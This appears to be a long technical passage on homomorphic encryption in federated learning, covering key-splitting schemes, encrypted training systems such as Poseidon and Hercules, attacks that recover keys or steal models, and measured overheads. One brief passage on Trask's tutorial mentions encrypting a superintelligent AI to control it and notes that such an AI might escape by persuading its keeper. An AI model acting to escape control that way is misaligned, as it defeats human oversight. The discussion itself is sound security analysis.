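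Split keys also have to stay secret through many rounds of decryption. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* reports that researchers have recovered secret keys from threshold schemes in several mainstream HE libraries. The standard defence is smudging noise, whose variance at a common security level has to be $2^{128}$ times that of ordinary encryption noise. Making room for this noise can double the amount of data that clients send.

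*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) describes a method that avoids most of this overhead. Clients encrypt under their own secret keys, without a public key, and the decryption procedure tracks the noise in the ciphertexts and cancels it. The smudging noise can then be as small as ordinary encryption noise. The method works only for averaging, but that is sufficient for federated averaging.

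Another attack works on systems in which different groups of clients decrypt in different rounds, as can happen when any seven out of ten are enough. By comparing partial decryptions from several groups, an attacker can cancel the smudging noise and recover parts of the key. *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics (2026)* generates new keys every round to counter this. The new keys also prevent a client that has left, or a thief who stole an earlier key, from reading later rounds. The system still assumes that its participants don't collude.

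The collusion limits that designers quote for these systems are not always comparable. Ma and colleagues say that their system withstands fewer than $N-1$ colluding clients out of $N$, or at most eight out of ten, even if the server helps them. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues prove security against the server and up to nine clients out of ten, but their definition of security lets the attackers learn whatever follows from the total and their own updates. Nine clients can therefore work out the tenth's update by the subtraction described earlier, so the proof is sound but doesn't cover that update.

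### When the server can read the model too

Split keys introduce a risk that a shared key doesn't have. Whoever collects all the partial decryptions can combine them with the encrypted total and read the global model. The server already has the total and is the obvious party to collect the partial decryptions.

*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Cross-Silo Federated Learning with Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Omar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes MASER, a system for organisations such as hospitals and banks. MASER encrypts updates under a combined public key, using the scheme of Ma and colleagues. The server adds the ciphertexts and sends the total to the clients, which return their partial decryptions. The server merges these to recover the total, divides it by the number of clients, rebuilds the full model and sends it to all the clients. The server and the clients therefore all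 hold a readable global model in every round.

MASER is a reasonable design for keeping each client's update from the server and the other clients. Al Omar and colleagues allow for malicious clients and point out that the participants may be competitors who want to learn about each other's data. But these competitors all receive the finished model. Hiding the model from the server as well requires keeping the partial decryptions from it, for instance by having the clients exchange them over channels the server can't read.

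Morona-Mínguez and colleagues argue that this should be the normal arrangement for a small group of institutions. The server's job is to coordinate, and the definition of federated learning doesn't require it to learn the result. They consider the server the main risk because it handles every update, while hospitals that know each other can rely on contracts and shared interests. Their argument is sound if the aim is to protect data, and it helps explain why so much work in this field assumes that clients will have access to the model.

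### A key held by the model owner

The natural way to try to stop clients from taking the model is to give the secret key only to the model owner. Clients could then encrypt their updates with the owner's public key but couldn't decrypt the combined result.

This puts the clients' data at risk. Suppose a firm owns the model, has the toy scheme's secret key, 37, and runs the server. It receives A's ciphertext, (1,675, 4,821), and calculates 1,675 + 4,821 × 37 = 180,052. The last four digits are 0052, so the firm knows that A's contribution was about 0.05. It can do the same for every weight and every client, so the clients are no better off than if they had sent the updates unencrypted. The firm can then try to reconstruct the training data from the updates.

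Someone other than the owner therefore has to add up the updates before the owner sees them. An independent aggregator without the secret key could collect and add the ciphertexts, then pass on only the total, (8,094, 2,211), which the owner would decrypt to −99. The aggregator would have to require a minimum number of clients per round, since the total for a single client is that client's update. It would also have to avoid giving the owner two totals that differ by a single client, because the owner could subtract one from the other to recover that client's update. If the owner and the aggregator collude, they can read every update, so the clients need some reason to believe that the two are independent.

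This arrangement resembles an older use of private addition. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues trace the standard security definition back to networks of wireless sensors and smart electricity meters. Under that definition, the adding party learns only the total, and the devices learn nothing about it, even if they all collude. A model owner would like the same guarantee, with clients in place of the devices.

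The comparison fails when the next round starts, because a client needs the current model to calculate its next update, whereas a meter can take its next reading without the neighbourhood's total consumption. If the client trains in the ordinary way, the owner has to decrypt the new global model before sending it out, so the client can steal it.

Withholding the last round's result from the clients would give the owner little protection against theft. The clients would still have the model from the previous round, which they could keep training on their own data, and one round late in training usually changes a model very little.

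A key held by the owner can therefore keep the model from the clients only if they can train without reading the weights. Splitting the key among the clients has the same limitation. It could in principle give every client a veto over decryption, but clients that need a readable model in every round can't use their veto without stopping the training. In Yıldırım and colleagues' system, the weights stay encrypted during local training, and the clients jointly decrypt only copies of the model to which the server has added noise.

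### A key held by a third party

Many designs include a trusted third party, but its role varies. In FedML-HE and the hybrid systems, it generates the keys and hands them out. The clients then hold the secret key, so the arrangement has all the weaknesses of a shared key, plus one more party that could leak the key.

A third party can instead hold the key and decrypt the total. The server sends it the encrypted total, and it returns the result to whoever should have it. No client can then read another's update, even with the server's help. But the third party can read the global model in every round, which makes it another potential thief. If it colludes with the server, the two can also read every client's update.

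*PoCoFL (2026)* spreads this trust over several parties. In its prototype, three aggregators each hold a share of the key and all three must take part in decryption, so two colluding aggregators can't read a client's update. A trusted dealer creates the shares. Since no aggregator can inspect an update, clients attach mathematical proofs that their encrypted updates are well formed and no larger than an agreed limit. The aggregators also prove that they decrypted correctly. These proofs deal with the tampering that HE alone can't prevent, but the system publishes the model at the end.

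### The thefts that encrypted updates prevent

Encrypted aggregation stops the server's operator from taking the model, provided that the operator never gets the secret key, a full set of partial decryptions or a copy of the model from a client. It also stops an intruder who breaks into only the server, and anyone who taps the network. It doesn't stop a client, an intruder who has broken into a client's machine, or a later recipient of the finished weights. With ten hospitals and one server, encryption reduces the number of places where an intruder could steal the weights from eleven to ten.

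How useful the encryption is depends on who owns the model. It protects a consortium of hospitals that own their model jointly and rent a server from a cloud company, because every member is entitled to the model and only the cloud company has to be kept out. A split key suits this case better than a shared one, because one careless member then can't expose the others' updates. Encryption also protects a group that fine-tunes a public model and wants to hide its changes from the company running the server.

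The usual design works against a firm that wants to improve its own model on other organisations' data. The firm would normally run the server, so it would be the only party unable to read the improved model, while every participating hospital or bank could decrypt it and keep a copy.

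## How can participants train a model they cannot read?

Participants can train a model they cannot read because training is arithmetic, and HE allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. In encrypted training, a client receives the weights as ciphertexts, combines them with its own unencrypted data and produces an encrypted update. Unlike a client in encrypted aggregation, it never needs a decrypted copy of the model.

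### One neuron

Take a model with a single weight $w$, which predicts $wx$ from an input $x$. The weight is 0.5, and the client has one example, with an input of 2 and a correct answer (the target) of 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on this example takes four calculations:

1. The prediction is 0.5 × 2 = 1.
2. The error is 1 − 3 = −2.
3. The gradient is the error times the input, −2 × 2 = −4. It measures how fast half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(wx-3)^2$, changes as the weight changes.
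4. The new weight is the old one minus the learning rate times the gradient, 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9.

The model now predicts 1.8, which is closer to 3.

The client knows every number here except the weight and whatever it calculates from it, so it can do all four steps in the toy encryption scheme without the secret key, 37. To multiply a hidden message by a known number, it multiplies both halves of the ciphertext. To add a known number, it adds to the first half only. Suppose the weight arrives as (4,393, 1,234), which encrypts 0.5 × 100 = 50 with a noise of 1.

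| Result | What the client does | Ciphertext it sees | What the key would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | Receives it | (4,393, 1,234) | 51, meaning 0.51 |
| Prediction | Multiplies by the input, 2 | (8,786, 2,468) | 102, meaning 1.02 |
| Error | Subtracts the target, 300 at this scale | (8,486, 2,468) | −198, meaning −1.98 |
| Gradient | Multiplies by the input, 2 | (6,972, 4,936) | −396, meaning −3.96 |
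| New weight | Multiplies the old weight by 10 and subtracts the gradient | (6,958, 7,404) | 906, meaning 0.906 |

The scheme can't multiply by 0.1, so in the last step the client multiplies the old weight by 10 instead, and the result has a scale of 1,000 rather than 100. The noise accounts for the difference between 0.906 and 0.9. The client knows that the new weight is 0.6 times the old one plus 0.6, but doesn't know either weight.

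However, the new ciphertext would reveal the client's data. Its second half, 7,404, is six times 1,234. Anyone who has both ciphertexts and knows the training procedure can work out that the multiplier is 10 minus the square of the input, so the input was 2 or −2. The first halves then reveal the corresponding target, 3 or −3. The client prevents this by adding a fresh encryption of zero, which it can make with the public key. This changes both halves unpredictably but adds only a little noise to the message. Sav and colleagues include this step, called re-randomisation, whenever a party sends out a ciphertext.

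### A second layer

If the neuron's output, called its activation, is then multiplied by a second weight of 0.8, the prediction is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the error is −2.2. Both the activation and the second weight are encrypted, so the client has to multiply one ciphertext by another. It has to do this again in the backward pass, which works back from the error through the layers to find each weight's gradient. The gradient for the first weight is the error times the second weight times the input, or −2.2 × 0.8 × 2 = −3.52, and the client can read only the input.

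Each such multiplication uses up a level. Multiplying by a readable number usually does too, because real inputs are fractions that need scaling. Sav and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a layer whose activation function is a polynomial of degree $d$ uses $2 + \lceil \log_2(d+1) \rceil$ levels in the forward pass and $3 + \lceil \log_2 d \rceil$ in the backward pass, where the brackets mean rounding up. With $d = 3$ that is nine levels per layer, or 27 for one training step on a three-layer network. Fresh ciphertexts in their main experiments had six levels. Delaying the rescaling saves some levels, but the network still can't complete a step without refreshing its ciphertexts. The single neuron would eventually need refreshed ciphertexts too, because each new weight has fewer levels left than the one before.

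The activation function is a further problem. Without one, a second layer is pointless, since multiplying by 0.5 and then by 0.8 is the same as multiplying by 0.4. A polynomial has to replace the usual functions, and training needs its slope as well as its value. The sigmoid substitute given earlier, $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{x}{4} - \frac{x^3}{48}$, has the slope $\frac{1}{4} - \frac{x^2}{16}$. At $x = 1$ this is 0.188, close to the true 0.197. At $x = 4$ it is −0.75, when the true slope is +0.018. A gradient calculated there would have the wrong sign and be about forty times too large, so it would move the weights in the wrong direction and perhaps send later inputs even further out of range.

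A designer who only wants predictions from a finished network can measure its internal values beforehand. During encrypted training those values keep changing and nobody can see them. Sav and colleagues take several precautions to keep them in a narrow range:

- The parties standardise their data, using statistics that they compute jointly without revealing them to one another.
- The size of the random starting weights depends on the size of the layer.
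- The learning rate is lower where necessary, so that the weights don't jump.

Sav and colleagues then fit each polynomial by least squares, which minimises the average squared gap between the polynomial and the function it approximates over the chosen interval. They replace ReLU with the smooth curve $\ln(1+e^x)$ before fitting. Image networks often also use max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. Finding the largest requires comparisons, so they use the average instead.

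### Trask's tutorial

Andrew Trask, blogging as iamtrask (2017), made an early proposal to prevent the theft of a neural network by encrypting it, in a tutorial with working code. His scheme left the data readable, whereas most work combining HE with neural networks had encrypted the data. A company would train a network normally, encrypt it, and send it with a public key to Party A, which would train it further on its own data. The company would then decrypt the result, encrypt it again under a different key, and send it to Party B. Neither party could use the network or tell that the other had received the same one.

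In this scheme, clients train the model one at a time, and their updates are not averaged. The scheme protects the model, but the company has readable weights from before and after each party's turn, so it can subtract one set from the other to get Party A's entire update. Trask's claim that users keep control of their data is true of the raw records but not of what the update reveals about them.

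The demonstration trained a network with eight hidden neurons to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The network's only non-linear function was a polynomial sigmoid at the output. The printed log breaks off after 1,042 reviews, of which the network had classified 75.6% correctly. The program decrypted its predictions during training to measure accuracy, so it had both the key and the data. The demonstration therefore shows that the arithmetic works, but it doesn't test the separation between owner and client on which the protection depends.

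The encryption was the weakest part. Trask used a scheme for vectors of whole numbers from Zhou and Wornell's *Efficient Homomorphic Encryption on Integer Vectors and Its Applications*, and warned that it might be less secure than the alternatives. *Cryptanalysis of a Homomorphic Encryption Scheme* (Bogos, Gaspoz and Vaudenay, 2016) had already described three attacks on it. One recovers the whole secret key if the attacker can get chosen ciphertexts decrypted. Part of the key is a block of random numbers, and a ciphertext with only one nonzero entry decrypts to a column of that block. In the tutorial's version the block has only one column, so a single decryption would be enough. A dishonest Party A could return such a ciphertext in place of trained weights, but it would still need to learn the company's decrypted result.

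A simpler flaw is that the printed code produces its noise by rounding down a random number between 0 and 1, which always gives zero. Without noise, anyone can calculate the secret key from the public one. Trask chose the scheme because it was easy to experiment with and pointed out that the idea works with any scheme that can add and multiply.

The tutorial also proposed using encryption to control a superintelligent AI, which could then affect the world only through outputs that a human chose to decrypt. A reader in the forum discussion *Building Safe A.I. A Tutorial for Encrypted Deep Learning* objected that such an AI could probably still escape, for instance by persuading its keeper to let it out. That objection does not affect whether a client can steal an ordinary model.

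### SPINDLE

Splitting the decryption key among the parties prevents the model's owner from seeing each client's update. *Scalable Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning* (Froelicher, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, 2020) describes a system called SPINDLE that does this with multiparty homomorphic encryption, requiring every party to take part in decryption. The model stays secret from everyone, even after training.

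SPINDLE as built trains only generalised linear models, which have a single layer that takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies at most one function to it. Logistic regression, for example, applies the sigmoid to give the probability of a yes. With only one layer, training doesn't need to propagate errors back through a series of encrypted activations. In each round, a client takes several training steps on its encrypted weights, and each step also pulls them towards the latest global weights so that the clients' weights don't drift apart. One party then combines the results while they are still encrypted.

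Choosing among more than two classes is harder, because the usual function, softmax, divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials. SPINDLE uses one polynomial for the exponential and another for the division. It first subtracts an approximate maximum from all the inputs, so that large inputs don't make the exponentials overflow. Froelicher and colleagues choose these polynomials to minimise the worst error instead of the average one, because a single very inaccurate value could ruin the calculation.

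In one test, ten parties held a total of 11,500 records with 90 features each. SPINDLE's logistic regression was 83.9% accurate, the same as with unencrypted training on the pooled data.

### Poseidon's protocol

Several of the same researchers then extended the approach to neural networks with more than one layer. The result was Poseidon, which they posted in 2020 and presented at the NDSS security conference in 2021. Its protocol has a setup stage and a round that the parties repeat:

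1. **Joint key generation.** Each party generates its own secret key, and together they produce one public key. They also agree on the network's layers, the polynomials, the learning rate and the number of rounds.
2. **Starting weights.** One party chooses the initial weights and encrypts them with the public key.
3. **Distribution.** That party sends the encrypted weights to all the others.
4. **Local training.** Each party runs its examples forwards and backwards through the encrypted network, one by one, and adds up the encrypted gradients. When a ciphertext is running out of levels, all the parties refresh it together.
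5. **Encrypted summation.** The parties form a tree. Each one adds its gradients to those it has received from the parties below it and passes the total upwards.
6. **Update.** The party at the top averages the gradients, multiplies by the learning rate and adjusts the encrypted weights. The next round begins at step 3.

A central server can replace the tree. *Secure Inference for Vertically Partitioned Data Using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) describes a version in which a server sends out the encrypted weights and collects the encrypted gradients.

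In federated averaging, a client may take many training steps before it reports back. A Poseidon client instead calculates gradients for a small batch (ten examples in the main experiments) without changing the weights, and the network takes one step per round. A network for recognising handwritten digits needed 1,000 rounds. The parties fix the number of rounds in advance because nobody can see whether the model has stopped improving.

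After training, the parties can decrypt the weights together, in which case any of them can keep a copy. Or they can leave the model encrypted and use it only for predictions. Someone who wants a prediction, whom Sav and colleagues call the querier, encrypts a record with the parties' public key. Any party can run the record through the encrypted network, with the others helping to refresh ciphertexts. All the parties then convert the encrypted answer into a ciphertext under the querier's own key without decrypting it, an operation called key switching. The querier can decrypt this answer, while the weights stay encrypted.

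### Refreshing a ciphertext together

Parties that share a key can refresh a ciphertext through collective bootstrapping, which is much faster than conventional bootstrapping. They jointly remove the old encryption and apply a new one, using random masks to hide the message in between.

Take the neuron's new weight, the ciphertext (6,958, 7,404), which contains 906. Split the key 37 as before, into 15 for client A and 22 for client B. The old ciphertext has room for four digits and the fresh one will have room for six. A picks a secret mask of 1,200 and B picks 700, and they agree on a public random number, 123,456. Leaving out the noise, each client sends two numbers:

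| | Removes the old encryption (last four digits) | Applies the new one (last six digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Client A | 7,404 × 15 + 1,200 → 2,260 | −123,456 × 15 − 1,200 → 146,960 |
| Client B | 7,404 × 22 + 700 → 3,588 | −123,456 × 22 − 700 → 283,268 |

Adding 2,260 and 3,588 to 6,958 and keeping the last four digits gives 2,806. This is 906 plus the two masks, and since neither client knows the other's mask, neither can recover 906. Adding the last column to 2,806 removes the masks and gives 433,034, the first number in the new ciphertext, (433,034, 123,456). To check, 433,034 + 123,456 × 37 = 5,000,906, and the last six digits are 906. In the real system, the masks come from a range so much larger than the message that the masked sum reveals practically nothing.

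In Sav and colleagues' method, the parties can also rearrange the value's slots or average some of them while it is masked but not encrypted, as long as each party does the same to its own mask. This takes almost no extra time, whereas the same operations under encryption would need slow rotations.

All the parties have to be online for every refresh, which suits ten hospitals much better than a changing population of phones.

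### Alternating packing

Computing a neuron's output requires adding numbers in different slots of a packed ciphertext. This takes rotations, each about a hundred times slower than an addition. The results then have to be in the right slots for the next layer, so Poseidon arranges the weights differently in alternate layers.

Suppose that a network has inputs 2 and 3, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The first hidden neuron has weights 1 and 2, so its value is 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. The second has weights 4 and 1, which gives 11. For the first layer, the ciphertext holds the weights that lead into each hidden neuron side by side: 1, 2, 4, 1. For the second layer, it holds the weights that lead out of each hidden neuron side by side: 1, 3, 2, 1. With the activation function left out, the calculation runs as follows:

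| Operation | Slots |
|---|---|
| Inputs, repeated | 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| Multiply by the first layer's weights | 2, 6, 8, 3 |
| Add a copy rotated one place to the left | 8, 14, 11, 5 |
| Set the second and fourth slots to zero | 8, 0, 11, 0 |
| Add a copy rotated one place to the right | 8, 8, 11, 11 |
| Multiply by the second layer's weights | 8, 24, 22, 11 |
| Add a copy rotated two places | 30, 35, 30, 35 |

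The outputs, 30 and 35, follow the same repeated pattern as the inputs, so a third layer could use the first layer's arrangement without any reshuffling.

The number of rotations grows with the logarithm of the layer's width, so doubling the width adds only one rotation to each of these sums. Poseidon also saves rotations in the backward pass, which multiplies by each weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Swapping them directly under encryption takes 70 rotations for a layer with 64 inputs and 64 neurons. Poseidon instead leaves the matrix unchanged and spreads out the vector, which takes 12.

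### Who can collude without learning the weights

Sav and colleagues prove that up to $N-1$ of the $N$ parties can pool everything they see without learning the weights or the last party's data. The colluders see only ciphertexts and masked values, and decryption needs the last party's share of the key. The proof doesn't cover what the colluders could work out from their own data. For example, encrypting the shared model can't stop nine of ten hospitals from training another model on their nine datasets.

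Nine colluding clients also cannot find the tenth's update by subtracting their own updates from the total, as they could in encrypted aggregation, because the total and their own updates are all encrypted. Yıldırım and colleagues make this point about their own system, where a client could read its local update only if every other client agreed. Each party can therefore block decryption of the model without stopping the training.

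The guarantee applies only to semi-honest parties. A malicious party could steal the model by submitting the encrypted weights for key switching as if they were the answer to a query. The other parties would see an ordinary-looking ciphertext and help switch it to the thief's key. Sav and colleagues discuss an extension to malicious parties, but their main proof does not cover them.

Encryption also hides only the weights. All the parties know the number and size of the layers, the polynomials and the learning rate, because they need them for training. Each client can keep the ciphertexts it receives, which are useless without the key. But if all the key shares leaked, even years later, the client could decrypt its copy. The parties therefore have to destroy their shares or keep protecting them after the project ends.

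### Accuracy compared with unencrypted training

Sav and colleagues compared Poseidon with unencrypted training of the same small networks, dividing the data evenly and at random among 10 or 50 parties. In the table, "pooled" means one party has all the data.

| Data | Parties | Pooled, usual activation functions | Pooled, polynomials | One party's data alone | Poseidon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
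| Breast cancer | 10 | 97.8% | 97.4% | 93.9% | 96.9% |
| Epileptic seizures | 10 | 93.6% | 91.2% | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| Credit card default | 10 | 81.4% | 80.9% | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 92.1% | 91.3% | 87.8% | 89.9% |
| House numbers | 50 | 68.4% | 68.1% | 35.1% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 63.6% | 62.0% | 28.0% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 50 | 43.6% | 41.8% | 8.2% | 41.1% |

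Poseidon was between 0.6 and 3.2 points less accurate than ordinary training on pooled data. Encryption caused only part of the loss. For the handwritten digits, switching to polynomials lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, dividing the training among ten parties lowered it by another 0.7, and encrypting the training lowered it by a further 0.7. For the seizure data, the polynomials accounted for 2.4 of the 3.2 points.

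The choice of activation function can matter more than any of this. In a separate test on the digits, with three parties and a wider network, Poseidon reached 92.5% accuracy with the smooth version of ReLU and 96.2% with a polynomial approximation of tanh, an S-shaped function like the sigmoid.

These results support only the claim that encrypted training of a small network can come close to unencrypted training of the same network. Sav and colleagues left residual networks and batch normalisation, which image classifiers commonly use to reach higher accuracy, for future work. They obtained the figures for the two sets of photographs by simulating Poseidon's polynomials and limited precision in ordinary software. They also chose settings such as the learning rate by trying many values on readable data. Real participants couldn't do that with their combined data, and would need a private way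 to agree on settings.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much a participant would gain by stealing the model. With ten parties, the shared model was only 0.5 to 3 points better than what each could train alone. With fifty parties, each with a much smaller share of the data, the difference was about 33 points.

### Hercules

In *Hercules*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) kept Poseidon's framework and replaced two of its parts. The first is the matrix arithmetic. Hercules packs whole matrices into ciphertexts and orders their entries so that multiplying two matrices needs few rotations. By the researchers' count, doubling the width of the matrices doubles the work, whereas earlier methods multiplied it by eight.

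The second change is a better substitute for ReLU and for max pooling. Both are easy to compute from the sign function, which is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. For example,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \frac{x\,(1 + \mathrm{sign}(x))}{2}.$$

A single polynomial would need a very high degree to approximate the sign function well, so Hercules applies a simple one repeatedly. A textbook example is $g(x) = (3x - x^3)/2$, for inputs between −1 and 1. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.44, then 0.61, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.996, while −0.3 moves towards −1 in the same steps. Using 0.996 as the sign of 0.3 gives a ReLU of 0.299. Numbers very close to zero take many more repetitions, but an inaccurate sign for them barely affects ReLU, because the right answer is close to zero anyway. Xu and colleagues report up to 4% higher accuracy than Poseidon, with much less computation and communication.

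Hercules also describes a different situation from Poseidon, whose example is a consortium of hospitals. In Hercules, a company pays users to train its model and must keep the weights secret from them throughout, which encrypted aggregation completely fails to do. The company runs the server, chooses the initial model and encrypts it before sending it out.

Hercules protects the model against $N-1$ colluding users, but it splits the key among the users and gives the server no share. If all $N$ users colluded, they could decrypt the company's model. The company could prevent this by holding a share itself, as every party in Poseidon does. After the last round, the users could convert the encrypted weights to the company's key, using the key switching that Poseidon uses for predictions. Only the company could then read the finished model, and it would never have seen any individual user's update.

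## How much computation and traffic does the encryption add?

Encrypted aggregation typically makes each update 15 to 30 times larger and the server's averaging several times slower, but clients train as fast as before. Encrypted training is slower than ordinary training by a factor of a thousand or more. A small network that a laptop could train in seconds takes many minutes or hours, and a modest image classifier takes days.

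### The size of an encrypted update

Each half of a CKKS ciphertext is a polynomial with $N$ coefficients, and each coefficient is a whole number smaller than $Q$, the large modulus that a fresh ciphertext starts with. Storing a number of that size takes $\log_2 Q$ bits, so the ciphertext takes up $2N \log_2 Q$ bits. It has $N/2$ slots, each with room for one weight. If the client fills them all, the cost per weight is

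$$\frac{2N \log_2 Q}{N/2} = 4 \log_2 Q \text{ bits.}$$

Ordinary software often stores a weight in 32 bits, so encryption makes the update larger by a factor of

$$\frac{4 \log_2 Q}{32} = \frac{\log_2 Q}{8}.$$

The growth in an update's size depends on $Q$, which has to be large if the ciphertext needs many levels. $N$ cancels out, so longer polynomials don't make an update larger as long as the client has enough weights to fill the slots.

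For a fixed $N$, a larger modulus $Q$ makes the encryption easier to break, so security sets an upper limit on $Q$. Sav and colleagues choose $N$ according to the Homomorphic Encryption Security Standard, a 2018 white paper that lists safe combinations of $N$ and $Q$. For $N$ = 8,192, the usual limit on $Q$ is 218 bits at 128-bit security, the level at which the best known attacks need about $2^{128}$ steps. The limit roughly doubles when $N$ doubles.

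With a 218-bit $Q$, an update grows by a factor of 218/8, or about 27. A model with seven billion weights takes up 28 GB at 32 bits per weight, so its encrypted update takes up about 760 GB. Jin and colleagues ran tests over a connection between the western United States and northern Europe that carried 15.6 MB per second. At that speed, a client would need half an hour to upload the unencrypted update and more than 13 hours to upload the encrypted one. It would then have to download the encrypted global model for the next round.

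Averaging needs a smaller modulus because it takes only one multiplication by a known number, or none if the clients apply the data weights before they encrypt. A $Q$ of 100 to 140 bits is enough, which reduces the growth to between 12 and 18 times.

### Measurements of encrypted aggregation

Jin and colleagues measured the overhead for models of very different sizes, with three clients and every weight encrypted. They used an eight-core processor.

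| Model | Weights | Readable update | Encrypted update | Growth | Processing time, readable | Processing time, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 101 | 1.1 KB | 266 KB | 241 times | 0.001 s | 0.2 s |
| Small image network | 1.66 million | 6.35 MB | 103 MB | 16.7 times | 0.06 s | 2.5 s |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 25.6 million | 97.8 MB | 1.58 GB | 16.6 times | 5.4 s | 47 s |
| BERT (language) | 109 million | 418 MB | 6.78 GB | 16.6 times | 20 s | 137 s |
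| Llama 2 (language) | 6.74 billion | 13.5 GB | 417 GB | 30.9 times | 40 min | 3.6 h |

The three middle rows fit the formula. Each ciphertext holds 4,096 weights and takes up 266 KB, or about 133 bits per coefficient, so the formula gives growth of 133/8, or 16.6 times. The linear model grows much more because its 101 weights leave nearly all of the 4,096 slots empty. Llama 2's ratio is higher because its unencrypted weights take up 16 bits each instead of 32. Compared with a 32-bit copy, its update grows by about 15.5 times.

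Jin and colleagues also tested the effect of packing on the small image network. With 4,096 weights per ciphertext, the update was 103 MB and processing took about 1.9 seconds. With only 1,024, three quarters of the space in each ciphertext was empty, the update grew to 407 MB, and processing took 7.8 seconds. Encoding the weights more precisely made almost no difference to time or size. The encrypted model was exactly as accurate as the unencrypted one with at least 33 bits of precision, but lost up to 1.85 percentage points of accuracy with 14 bits.

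Three studies from 2026 report growth ranging from 2.25 times to about 30,000 times. The differences come mainly from packing and from how much of the message the clients encrypt.

*FedHENet* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figure. Its clients share a fixed, ready-made image network and train only a final layer on top of it, in a single round, by solving a system of equations instead of making repeated updates. Each client sends three matrices but encrypts only one, which links the features of its images to the correct answers. Encryption made the message 2.25 times larger and added less than 5% to the running time. A fully encrypted message would be unlikely to grow so little, because at 27-fold growth, encrypting just one twentieth of a message would more than double its size.

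In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict heart attacks and heart failure from the records of about 660,000 people in Sweden. They divided the records among four clients, two of which ran on other companies' cloud machines. The network had only 66 weights (264 bytes), but the encrypted update was 5.4 MB, about 20,000 times as large. Their $Q$ was 140 bits and their $N$ was 8,192, so the settings are within the security limit and one ciphertext is at most 287 KB. All 66 weights would fit in a small part of one ciphertext, but the update was the size of about 19, so the software probably encrypted the network in many small pieces.

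For a network this small, the waste hardly matters. Encryption took 13 milliseconds and decryption 7. The run of 250 rounds took 17.7 hours with encryption and 10.5 without. Encryption and decryption can't explain the gap, since 20 milliseconds per round adds up to five seconds per client. A run that used differential privacy instead of encryption took 17.4 hours. With a simpler model of 11 weights, the encrypted run was slightly faster than the ordinary one, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to chance. They report an encrypted update of only 1.8 KB for that model, but a complete ciphertext with their settings would be far larger, so this figure isn't good evidence of low overhead.

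Böhm, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Resource Cost of Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Quantum Federated Learning*, report the largest increase in the size of the weights. They trained networks to recognise brain tumours in scans. Some of the networks had a few layers designed for a quantum computer, which the researchers simulated on ordinary processors, but nearly all the weights were conventional. Encryption increased the size of the weights from at most 0.02 MiB to between 257 and 519 MiB (one MiB is about 1.05 MB).

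The software almost certainly gave each weight its own ciphertext instead of packing many weights into one. The networks with 2,052, 2,241 and 4,145 weights grew to 256.8, 280.4 and 518.7 MiB when encrypted, which is about 128 KiB per weight in every case. With packing, the first two would have been almost the same size, because each would have fitted into a single ciphertext with 4,096 slots. Böhm and colleagues attribute the growth to untuned settings and the separate encryption of each layer, but networks with so few layers would have needed only a few ciphertexts.

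These sizes are for the model that the server sends out. Each client's upload was about two and a half times larger, reaching 659 MiB for one of the smaller networks. The server's calculations probably account for the difference, since they use up levels and leave a smaller modulus. With 20 clients, the server received about 13 GiB per round. Encryption increased the server's memory use from less than 1 GiB to more than 50 GiB, and the time for averaging from a fraction of a second to about a minute. Total training time for the plain image network rose by only 17%, from 205 to 240 minutes, because the clients spent most of that time on ordinary training.

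Böhm and colleagues conclude that the overhead is too high for most real applications, but their measurements support this only for their own implementation. A network with 12.9 million weights ran out of memory on their cluster even with 200 GB available, while Jin and colleagues encrypted BERT, which is more than eight times larger, on a machine with 32 GB.

### Making the updates smaller

Packing many numbers into one ciphertext was a problem before CKKS became common. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of a Paillier ciphertext as 4,096 or 6,144 bits. If each ciphertext holds one 32-bit weight, encryption makes an update at least 128 times as large. *BatchCrypt* (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) rounds the numbers to a few bits and packs many of them into one Paillier ciphertext. A 4,096-bit ciphertext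 can hold a 2,048-bit message, which has room for a hundred 20-bit numbers, so each number takes up about 41 bits of ciphertext.

Frery and colleagues save traffic in two further ways. One is to send a short seed in place of the half $a$ of a fresh ciphertext. That half is purely random, so the server can generate the same numbers from the seed, which cuts the upload almost in half. The client must encrypt with the secret key, as clients that share one key can, because encrypting with the public key makes both halves depend on a calculation. The download stays the same size because no single seed produces the sum of many clients' random halves.

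The server can make the result smaller by modulus switching, which divides both halves of the ciphertext by the same number and gives up some precision. In the system that Frery and colleagues built, the modulus is 39 bits on the way to the server and 26 bits on the way back. Each ciphertext also holds one number per coefficient, or 2,048 in all, which is twice as many as CKKS slots allow. With the seed, an encrypted number costs about 39 bits to upload, barely more than an ordinary 32-bit one. (The system protects a client's text while a server helps to fine-tune a public language model. The client can read everything, so it doesn't protect a model from clients.)

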